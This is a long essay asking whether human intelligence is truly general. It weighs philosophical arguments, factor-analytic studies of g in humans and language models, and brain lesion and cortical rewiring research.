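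In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divides his case into hardware and software. On hardware, he says that brains are Turing complete, so only speed and memory limit the programs they can run. He grants that these limits matter. For instance, some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve by hand. But technology can increase both speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives the same answer to people who worry that humans will one day be to AI as insects are to humans.

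According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks extra memory might not be enough for people to understand everything. Rees's argument is that just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, people may be unable to understand something beyond it that aliens can, because alien brains have special hardware for it. Deutsch replies that any such hardware could only be a computer. It would receive signals from the rest of the brain and send signals back, so engineers could in principle give people an artificial device that calculated the same signals.

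This assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does. In an essay featured by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch argues that the assumption follows from the known laws of physics. He rejects the suggestion that brains use quantum computation or unknown physics.

If Deutsch is right, people who are willing to alter their brains could eventually grasp any idea. But a person who needs an implant to grasp an idea can't grasp it without one. The argument also applies to apes, which Deutsch tells Patel could probably run a human intellect if someone made intricate changes to their neurons. So his hardware argument doesn't show that people as they are now can understand everything, any more than it shows that apes can.

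The argument therefore depends mostly on the software, meaning the ability to create explanations. Patel asks whether all humans really have this ability, citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people have trouble adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answers that these adults, except those with brain damage, could learn quantum computing if they wanted to enough and absorbed the culture it belongs to. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it.

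That makes the theory very hard to test, because we can blame any failure on a lack of interest, background or time. Deutsch acknowledges that no experiment could prove it wrong, but argues that the alternative is a bad explanation. People can say that any unsolved problem is beyond human understanding, so the claim is worthless unless they can explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable propositions, by proving that no method can settle them. Even then, Deutsch says, understanding need not stop. If the laws of physics contained a function that no program could calculate, physicists could call it *f*(*x*) and study its properties.

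Prehistory poses a problem for Deutsch's view. If our ancestors became universal explainers, we might expect them to have started inventing things quickly, but almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch thinks they used their creativity to copy one another. Nobody can imitate a complicated new skill, such as making fire, without guessing what each step is for, and he thinks early cultures brutally suppressed any other use of the imagination. This may be true, but the suppression would have had to be remarkably effective. The long standstill would also make sense if people needed writing and large societies, as well as capable brains, before they could explain very much.

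### Has anyone met an incomprehensible animal?

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, concludes that humans can model anything that anyone can model, up to the limits of their working memory. One of his reasons is that people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing, even when they can't do it themselves. If intelligence came only in many special kinds, he argues, we should sometimes see an octopus do something that clearly helps it and be unable to work out how or why. He also thinks that more of the universe would baffle us if we lacked general intelligence.

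The history of research on bats supports him. In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that bats he had blinded could still avoid obstacles. Nobody could explain this properly until 1938, when Donald Griffin and the physicist George Pierce used an electronic detector to pick up the bats' ultrasonic cries. People cannot hear ultrasound and have no instinct for navigating by it, but they came to understand how bats use it once they had an instrument that could detect it.

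However, understanding an animal's trick is a fairly easy test of universality. One reply to Ruthenis was that people might be smarter than octopuses without being at any ceiling. Similarly, a mathematician who can follow everything in a school textbook may not be able to follow all of mathematics. Ruthenis's evidence counts against the human mind being narrowly specialized, since a narrow specialist would probably fail to understand some animals' tricks. But it doesn't show whether the mind is universal or just much broader than an octopus's, and it leaves out any animal abilities that people have failed to notice.

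### Problems and mysteries

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky began to divide open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He compared people to rats, which can learn their way through many mazes but will never learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they cannot form the idea of a prime.

Chomsky thinks humans are in the same position on some questions, because what makes a mind good at learning some things makes it worse at learning others. Children learn their first language from patchy evidence because they are born expecting languages to have a certain kind of structure. The same expectations would make a language with a very different structure hard or impossible for them to learn. If our ability to do science also depends on inborn expectations, it will never lead us to some theories.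 In *Language and Problems of Knowledge* (1988), he suggests that a species with a different kind of mind might find some of our mysteries trivial.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor calls this limitation "epistemic boundedness". He argues that it would affect a mind with a single general-purpose mechanism as well as a mind made of modules, each specialised for one kind of problem. The general-purpose mind would still have to build its ideas out of something. If it built them all from sensations, as some empiricist philosophers believed, it could never have an idea that wasn't a combination of sensations.

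In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), Colin McGinn argues that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people have no way to discover that property. They can't find it by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not their brains, or by examining a brain, which shows them objects arranged in space but no experiences. McGinn argues that they also can't infer it from what they observe in the brain, as physicists infer the existence of atoms, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts. In his view, the explanation involves nothing supernatural, and another kind of mind might find it easy.

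McGinn's argument is more specific than Chomsky's, so its possible flaws are easier to see. Its weakest part is the claim that no chain of inference can lead from observations of the brain to an explanation of experience. Physicists began with ordinary observations and inferred curved spacetime and quantum states, which are nothing like anything people perceive. It is hard to be sure in advance that similar reasoning about the brain will never explain experience.

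*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a simpler comparison by the mathematician Richard Hamming. Dogs can smell odours that we can't, and there are wavelengths of light that we can't see. Given how our brains evolved, Hamming asked, why should it be surprising if "there are thoughts we cannot think"? It shouldn't be surprising, but his examples don't give us a reason to expect such thoughts. Nobody can see infrared light, yet people discovered it, built cameras for it and explained how it works. Missing a sense didn't prevent them from having the concept. An unthinkable thought would have to be one that no instrument, diagram or equation could make thinkable.

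### Stating the question

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the best-known reply to this pessimism in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He points out that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, let alone the answer. People do understand questions about consciousness and free will, or at least well enough to argue about them. Dennett also uses Chomsky and Fodor's own view against them, that people can in principle parse any grammatical sentence of their language. He asks why people couldn't read the solution to the problem of consciousness if it could be written out in a book of English sentences.

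The book could be too long for anyone to finish, or it could depend on a concept that English has no words for. Readers can also parse a sentence without understanding it. Most English speakers can find the subject and verb in "the Lagrangian is invariant under local gauge transformations", a statement from particle physics, without knowing what it means. They could learn, but only because humans can acquire the concepts involved, and whether humans can acquire every concept they would need is the point in dispute. Dennett's comparison with the monkey is more effective against McGinn, whose mystery people can state. It doesn't help with questions that would never occur to us, which are the ones to worry about if people resemble Chomsky's rats.

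People can extend their concepts beyond what comes naturally. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's remark that humans are effectively unable to handle four dimensions or more, and nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a teenager can work out the length of its diagonal. A square with sides of one metre has a diagonal of √(1² + 1²), or √2 metres, and a cube's diagonal is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or √3 metres. Adding another term gives √4, so the four-dimensional cube's diagonal is two metres. A mathematician who works with such shapes every day can go much further, spotting mistakes and guessing correctly which theorems are true. It would be odd to say that she doesn't understand the shapes because she can't picture them.

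Language and notation therefore let people think things that their senses and intuitions don't provide for, in addition to the gains that researchers have measured from writing and working in groups. As Fodor could point out, the teenager built the new idea out of old ones, such as squares, sums and distances, so a fixed stock of basic concepts probably does set a limit. But that limit could be very distant, since a universal Turing machine can perform any possible computation with a few symbols and a few rules.

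Length may be a greater obstacle than missing concepts. Suppose the simplest correct theory of something takes a billion pages to state, and no part of it makes sense without the rest. No human could understand it. Deutsch would call this a limit of memory, which technology could remove. The LessWrong commenter quoted earlier would say that a limit on quantity has become a limit on which theories people can entertain at all. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference doesn't matter to someone trying to understand the theory with an ordinary brain. A computer might check such a theory line by line, as computers now check some proofs, but a person who trusted the result still wouldn't understand the theory.

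Nobody can prove that human thought has limits by producing a thought that humans cannot think. Past successes are a good reason to doubt anyone who declares a particular question beyond human understanding, since for more than a century people could have said the same about how Spallanzani's bats navigated. They are a weaker reason to think that no question is beyond human understanding, because they include only questions that somebody managed to ask.

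### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, who also wrote *Human ≠ AGI*, thinks he can prove that humans are not general without finding a thought that humans cannot think. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if some other agent can learn even one task that no human can.

Yampolskiy offers several candidates for tasks that people can't do without computers, all of which machines had already done. They include estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, working out a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of the back of the eye whether the patient smokes. He says that even a simple calculator wouldn't help. These examples are plausible, but he doesn't report that anyone has seriously tried to train people on them, and people do learn some surprising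 skills when they get enough practice with feedback.

He also suggests that researchers could identify unlearnable tasks without training anybody, by estimating how fast people take in information on a task and showing that even 120 years, a generous lifespan, would be too short. For example, someone who studied one example a second for sixteen hours a day would see about 2.5 billion examples in 120 years. A task that required a trillion examples would take that person more than 47,000 years, while a computer might process them in an afternoon.

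This is a good way to establish a practical limit, but the number of examples a task requires depends on the learner's priors. A child can learn to recognise a giraffe from a few pictures, while a program that starts with less suitable assumptions may need thousands. To show that no human could learn the task, researchers would have to rule out every shortcut a human might find, including being told the rule. Since this is a limit of speed, it also doesn't show that the task involves anything a person couldn't understand.

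Even so, Yampolskiy's conclusion is almost certainly true by his definition, but that definition also excludes everything else. By Putnam's argument, every computable learner, including any AGI that anyone could build, fails on some sequence that another program could predict perfectly with hardly any more computation. An AI that contains many algorithms and chooses among them fails in the same way, because the combination is itself a learner, although Yampolskiy suggests that such an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems.

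He also uses "general" in a looser sense. An agent with "limited domain generality" is general within some set of tasks, and he says that humans, dolphins, elephants and mice all are, over sets that overlap. No mind that anyone could build meets his strict definition, and a mouse meets the loose one, so we can't use either to measure how much more general a person is than a mouse.

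## What human test scores show

For more than a century, psychologists have used "general intelligence" to name something they can measure. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Good readers might instead have been worse than average at arithmetic, since time spent on words is time not spent on numbers. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed that a single factor, which he called g, underlies this pattern.

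### From four tests to one factor

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose that several hundred adults take four tests, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Picture puzzles | Memory for lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
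| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Picture puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory for lists | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

We can use factor analysis to check whether one unmeasured quantity, called a factor, could account for all six correlations. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. If nothing else connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. We can therefore find the square of vocabulary's loading by multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Using arithmetic and memory instead gives 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35 = 0.64. Both calculations give the same result, so one factor is enough. The other loadings are 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory.

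A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, which average 43.5 per cent. Some researchers instead calculate the first principal component, which gives a larger share, about 57 per cent for this table, because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Real correlations never agree exactly, so a computer calculates the loadings that fit best and adds more factors if one leaves too much unexplained.

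In real test batteries, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Two people with the same g can therefore differ a great deal on any particular test.

Tests also form clusters. Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g would predict. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll surveyed many published factor analyses and arranged human abilities in three levels. Narrow abilities, such as verbal fluency, are at the bottom. Broad abilities are in the middle, such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they have built up from experience. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so a second factor analysis, performed on them, produces g at the top.

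The same pattern appears outside Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) reanalysed 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people. A single factor emerged directly in 71 of the sets, and a second analysis like Carroll's produced one in 23 of the other 26. The first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variation on average.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected this picture in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily, plus one for understanding other people and one for understanding oneself. He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other natural things. As evidence, he pointed to people with brain damage who lose one ability and keep the rest, and to prodigies who excel at only one.

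Scores on tests of language, number and spatial reasoning, which are standard in intelligence batteries, correlate almost everywhere researchers have looked. They would not correlate if these intelligences were independent. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and social tests had substantial loadings on a common factor, while the musical, bodily and self-understanding tests had lower loadings.

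Gardner objected that tests like these rely on language and logic even when they are meant to measure something else. That could explain some of the correlation between scores on different tests, but it hardly explains why language and logic scores correlate with each other. His theory is more plausible for music and movement, which ordinary test batteries leave out. He is also right that people have uneven profiles of ability, but Carroll's hierarchy allows for that too.

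### Four explanations of the same correlations

Many psychologists think g is a real ability that causes the test scores. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare this view to reading several cheap thermometers, which give correlated readings because they all respond to the same temperature. Candidates for the common cause of test scores include processing speed, working memory capacity and control of attention. Van der Maas and colleagues object that researchers still don't agree on which it is after a century of work. They point out that g could instead be like an economic index, which summarises companies' performance without causing it.

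Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation of this kind in 1916, suggesting that the mind has a huge number of small elements, or "bonds", and that every test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, which vary independently from person to person. Vocabulary uses a random 6,400 of them, arithmetic 4,900, puzzles 3,600 and memory 2,500. On average, vocabulary and arithmetic will share 3,136 bonds, so their correlation will be 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900), or 0.56. The same calculation reproduces every other number in the table above, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g.

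In 2006 van der Maas and other colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can put the rule behind a puzzle into words, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In their model, each ability *x* has its own limit *K*, which depends on genes and environment, but other abilities can push it higher. With only two abilities and a helping effect of strength *c*, growth stops when

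*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *c x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *c x*₁.

If *c* is 0.3 and both limits are 10, both abilities end up at about 14.3. Raising only the first limit to 13 increases the first ability to 17.6 and the second to 15.3. If the two limits varied equally and independently across many children, the final abilities would correlate at 0.55. Van der Maas and colleagues report that when all the helping effects are equal, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

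Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, builds on Thomson's theory and is more specific. Most test questions need some processes that are specific to words, numbers or shapes, and some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No single process is needed for every question, but many kinds of test need the executive ones. Strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of coping with the executive part of a problem and a 90 per cent chance of coping with the verbal part has a 54 per cent chance of solving it. The same executive weakness would also lower their chance of solving a spatial problem, so verbal and spatial scores correlate.

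### Telling the explanations apart

Correlations from a single round of testing can't show which of the four explanations is right, because all four can produce them. Researchers can learn more by testing the same people as they grow. Mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in one ability will later gain more in another. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested 227 children at about the ages of six, seven and eight. Children with larger vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and better reasoners made larger gains in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the results best, and a model in which g drove the growth of both abilities fitted them worst. Mutualism is the more flexible model, but that alone doesn't explain its better fit. When Kievit and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in which g drove growth, their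 method correctly preferred the g model 999 times.

This is good evidence that abilities help one another, but it comes from only two tests, and a stimulating home or school might make a child's strength in one subject lead to gains in another. A stronger test would be to teach extra vocabulary to randomly chosen children and see whether their reasoning improved more than other children's. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that such transfer is often weak, but their model can produce the whole pattern of positive correlations from weak effects between only some abilities.

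*Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports genetic correlations above 0.5, and often near 1, between abilities as different as verbal and spatial skill, which means that much the same genes influence both. A single cause could explain this, but so could Thomson's bonds or mutualism. A gene that improved one of Thomson's bonds would affect every test that used it. Under mutualism, a gene that helped vocabulary would also help reasoning later on.

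Researchers can also interfere with one process at a time. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes an experiment in which people solved difficult pattern puzzles while doing a second task. Burdening their executive processes lowered their scores, but burdening their short-term storage of sounds or images didn't. Process overlap theory predicts this result, but so does the view that g is simply control of attention. To tell these views apart, researchers would have to show that there are several executive processes and that different tests depend on different ones. Conway and colleagues admit that their theory doesn't yet specify what the processes are. Several of the explanations may well be partly right.

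### Differences between people

The g factor describes how people differ from one another, not the range of tasks they can do or learn. Even if psychologists proved that g was a single ability, it wouldn't follow that human intelligence is general-purpose.

If everyone gained the ability to navigate by echoes, all equally well, human abilities would be broader but g would be unchanged, because a skill that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. Similarly, a psychologist would find no g in a population of identical clones, even if they could all do everything that the cleverest people on Earth can do.

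Real data show something similar on a smaller scale. In *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) compared three groups of Austrians, 1,392 people in all, who took the same intelligence test around 2005, 2011 and 2018. Scores rose in every part of the test, but the common factor, g, became no stronger. The measure of its strength fell from 0.908 to 0.892, a change small enough to be chance. So people can get better at a range of tests without g accounting for more of the variation.

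The factor is also a poor guide to how abilities are related within one person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults do the same nine tasks on about 100 different days. People who were better than others at one task tended to be better at the rest. But when someone had a good day on one task, they often didn't have a good day on the others. On an index of how evenly the nine tasks shared one factor, with a maximum of 3, the differences between people scored 2.93. The day-to-day changes scored only 1.06 after the researchers removed the effects of practice. A general ability could still exist if it hardly changed from day to day, because it could affect every score without causing the daily changes. But correlations across a population aren't enough to show that each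 person has such an ability.

The same goes for the physical g factor in Chollet's comparison with fitness. Even with clusters below it, perhaps including one for lung capacity, it wouldn't show whether people could survive on Venus.

Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, since there would be no point in including others. Testers would likewise drop an athletics event held on Venus, because everyone would score zero and the results would not correlate with those of any other event. Psychologists also check that a test is valid by seeing whether it predicts things people value, such as success at school. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, add that testers remove questions that everyone can answer. A set of tests therefore covers a narrow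 band of difficulty within the range of human abilities, and the general factor calculated from the scores cannot show how far that range extends.

Researchers have even reported a common factor in mice, whose intelligence few people would call general-purpose. But a common factor is as compatible with a wide range of abilities as with a narrow one, so the fitness comparison doesn't show that human intelligence is specialised.

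### The same factor in language models

AI language models show that the size of the general factor has little to do with breadth. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, treating the models as people and the benchmarks as mental tests. It covered the scores of 96 model configurations, some of them the same model at different settings, on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding, office work and other skills. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation.

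That is well above the usual human figure, as were the results for much weaker models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a share of 92 per cent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, although on only four benchmarks. If a larger share meant a more general mind, those early models would have been more general than people.

The figures are high partly because the models differ so much in overall quality. If psychologists tested children aged five to fifteen together, nearly all the scores would correlate, because older children do better at almost everything. Release date has a similar effect on language models' scores. In Zhu's data it accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the sample was too small to rule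 out chance. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. So the improvement of models over time probably explains part of the factor, but not all of it.

Shared training could explain much of the rest. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. If one company collects more and better text than another, its model may improve at law, chemistry and programming together, even if it learns each subject separately. Many models are also closely related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found a general factor, and a separate factor for each benchmark, among more than 4,000 openly available models. But many of these were modified versions of a few originals, so counting them separately is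 like testing sets of twins and treating them as unrelated people.

Still, test scores don't always yield a single factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors. A model's strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to its truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. One factor alone accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, about the same as g does in people, but it fitted the correlations badly. The strong factor on tests of knowledge and skill is therefore a real finding about those models, because the statistics wouldn't produce one from every set of scores.

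To test whether the factor comes from a shared mechanism, researchers could train models of the same size on non-overlapping collections of text, some rich in law and others in chemistry or code. If the models that were best at law still tended to be best at chemistry, differences in their training text could hardly be the reason. Even then, the factor would describe differences between models on tasks that people had chosen, not how many other tasks the models could learn.

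## What brains show: one general mechanism or many special ones

Test scores can't show whether one mechanism or many lies behind a person's abilities, but brain studies provide other evidence. Researchers can record which regions become more active during a task, see which abilities people lose when a stroke or tumour destroys a region, and rewire animals' brains.

### Three designs for a mind

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor divided the mind into two kinds of system. Perception and language depend on specialised modules, which work quickly and automatically, without using most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after someone measures them. The modules pass their results to a central system, which forms beliefs. Fodor argued that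 this system could not be a module, because anything a person knows might be relevant to any question. Remembering something about tides, for instance, might help a detective solve a murder.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of special mechanisms to the whole mind, a view known as massive modularity. They proposed many such mechanisms, for problems like choosing a mate, avoiding poison and detecting cheats. They argue that a mind without special mechanisms would face too many possibilities. If someone can take any of 100 actions each minute, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sequences of actions over six minutes. They also argue that some useful facts can't be learned in one lifetime. An early human could hardly have discovered by trial and error that siblings tend to have less healthy children together, but an inborn aversion to incest would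 have much the same effect as knowing it.

The argument from too many possibilities, like the no-free-lunch theorem, counts against a mind with no priors. It supports many special mechanisms less strongly, because some very general methods also reduce the possibilities. If a learner can tell after each step whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 600 attempts to find the right six actions, and this method works for both cooking and algebra. Fodor himself rejected massive modularity. He pointed out that a mechanism for detecting cheats works only if something identifies which situations involve an exchange, and whatever does that must deal with a wider range of situations than the cheat detector does.

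In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed a third design, in which the whole neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, carries out one basic process. He noted that the neocortex's layers and circuits look similar almost everywhere. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision mainly because it receives signals from the eyes.

### Compact or assembled

The LessWrong post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* addresses a similar question about minds of any kind. General intelligence would be compact if a single method, not composed of narrower ones, could solve real-world problems efficiently; otherwise it would have to be an ensemble of specialised methods. The post argues that human intelligence is an ensemble, partly because of how people recognise faces. Damage to one brain region can leave people unable to tell faces apart although they still recognise objects, and very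 rarely the reverse happens. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The post says people probably have some general machinery for planning and abstraction, but suggests that they become good at a new task by growing specialised circuits for it.

A commenter objected that there are three possibilities. A mind could apply one process to every task, it could have a fixed set of special processes and be nearly helpless outside them, or it could build new special processes as it needed them. The post's author agreed that humans build new ones. This ability matters more to a mind's breadth than whether the mind is compact.

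Specialists are also of little use together unless they can communicate. Stuart Armstrong, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, imagines minds with scores out of 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get each mind's overall power. A social specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, and so does a spatial specialist with 5, 100 and 5. If they combined perfectly, they would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. But they might interfere with each other so much that together they scored only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either has alone. The numbers are invented, but any mind assembled from specialists has to get them to work together without too much interference.

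### A network for hard tasks

The human brain has a network that may help to solve this problem. The neuroscientist John Duncan named it the multiple-demand network because it becomes more active during almost any difficult task. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, describe it as nine patches spread over the frontal, parietal and temporal parts of the brain. They scanned people as they moved their eyes step by step through a maze on a screen. In the main task, people chose the step that took them closer to a goal. In the control task, only one step was open each time, so they made similar eye movements without choosing. Choosing increased activity in all nine patches, much as memory tasks and mental rotation do. It also strongly activated neighbouring regions that deal with visual attention, probably because the task was visual.

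Mione and colleagues, including Duncan, propose that the patches have access to different kinds of information and combine them into a model of the current task. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes goal neglect, which can happen when this process fails. People with major damage to the frontal lobes sometimes break the rules of a task even though they understand them.

Scans show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Brain damage is better evidence of dependence. An injury also changes what one person can do, so studying it avoids a weakness of the g factor, which describes how people differ. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) studied 80 patients and linked the loss of fluid reasoning to damage in particular frontal and parietal regions.

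Some of those regions lie next to regions that specialise in language, so damage to those language regions might have caused the loss. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested this with the same 80 patients. They mapped the multiple-demand network by scanning 63 healthy people, and the language network by scanning 220 others as they read sentences and lists of made-up words. Then they estimated how much of each network each patient had lost. They also used age and a reading test to estimate each patient's reasoning ability before the injury, and compared this with the patient's current scores on puzzles.

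Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more reasoning ability (a correlation of −0.304), while damage to the language network had almost no correlation with that loss (0.043). When patients had to list as many words as they could that began with a given letter, damage to the language network predicted worse scores (−0.275), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not. This is good evidence that language and reasoning depend on different parts of the adult brain. However, damage to the multiple-demand network accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in how much reasoning ability patients lost. The study also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, although Woolgar and colleagues cite other research in which people with severe aphasia could still do many kinds of complex thinking.

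Larger studies disagree about the location. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues gave a twelve-question pattern test to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people averaged 8.67 correct answers, patients with left frontal lobe damage 7.71, and patients with right frontal lobe damage 6.49. Patients with damage elsewhere did about as well as healthy people. The extent of damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict scores, but the researchers measured extent as the share of the injury that lay inside the network. By that measure, a small injury entirely inside the network counts as 100 per cent, while a large one that destroys more of the network may count as 40. Their result therefore doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, which was based on how much of the network patients had lost.

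Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, also found the right frontal lobe important, in 247 patients from the same hospital. One of their tests asked people to spot when a question had no definite answer, such as whether Diane is smarter than Heather if Sarah is smarter than both. A Cambridge thesis, *The Role of the Multiple-Demand System in Fluid Intelligence and Selective Attention* (2024), supports Duncan's account more closely. In 174 patients, damage to a network much like the one he describes predicted a loss of reasoning ability, even after allowing for damage to other networks. But the thesis could not separate this effect from the effect of the injury's total size.

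Studies have located g in different places. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked it to frontal and parietal regions and the fibres connecting them in 241 patients. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, studied 473 patients and linked it mainly to regions towards the back of the left hemisphere and the fibres beneath them. Many of their tests involved words, which may partly explain the result. They also made separate maps of the damage that impaired language, memory, processing speed and visual-spatial ability. These maps became more distinct once they removed the influence of g.

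Researchers do not yet agree on which regions matter most for reasoning. But damage to some regions affects many kinds of task, which would be hard to explain if the brain were made only of separate modules. Damage to other regions mostly affects one kind of task, which we couldn't explain if the brain used all its parts for everything.

### Rewired ferrets and blind readers

If Mountcastle was right, a piece of cortex should learn to handle whatever signals it receives. LeCun predicted that a baby with a scrambled optic nerve would never see normally, which implies that there is a limit to what cortex can learn to handle.

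Nobody has performed such an operation on a child, but in the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry did something similar to frogs. He cut the optic nerve and turned the eye upside down. The fibres grew back to their original targets, and the frogs lunged at food in the wrong direction and did not learn to correct the mistake. Frogs have no neocortex, however, so they are a poor guide to what a child could learn.

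Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur published a more relevant experiment on ferrets in 2000. Soon after the ferrets were born, surgeons had redirected fibres from their eyes to the part of the brain that normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer describe the results in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). The auditory cortex came to respond to light, and patches of it responded best to lines at particular angles, as in a normal visual cortex. The researchers trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals recognised light as light even when they had to rely mainly on the new pathway, and they lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

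The experiment shows that the auditory cortex can support some vision if it receives the right signals early enough. It doesn't refute LeCun's prediction, because the surgeons rerouted the fibres without scrambling them. The rewired auditory cortex contained an orderly map of the visual scene, so neighbouring signals still came from neighbouring points.

Makin and Krakauer think neuroscientists have exaggerated how much the brain can reorganise itself. In their view, a region has truly reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a new computation on it, and thereby changes what the animal can do. They argue that the ferrets don't meet this standard, because noticing a light only requires detecting a signal, which auditory cortex does anyway. This understates the ferrets' abilities a little, since von Melchner and colleagues reported that they could also tell coarse stripes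 from fine ones through the new pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision. But Makin and Krakauer are right that visual and auditory cortex have similar circuits to begin with. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the surgeons had sent the same signals to the prefrontal cortex.

People born blind are the most famous human example. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer note that the pulses did more harm there than over the area that controls the reading hand and receives touch from it, which would be strange if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Most of the activity is in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. These areas tend to respond to the same kinds of things in blind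 people as in sighted people. For example, one that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of hands in blind people.

Experiments on deaf cats fit this pattern. Researchers cooled an auditory area that normally locates sounds, which temporarily shut it down. Deaf cats became much worse at locating lights on one side, but hearing cats did not. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first arrive, had no such effect on the deaf cats. In deaf cats, the cooled area had apparently still been used to locate things, but by sight instead of hearing.

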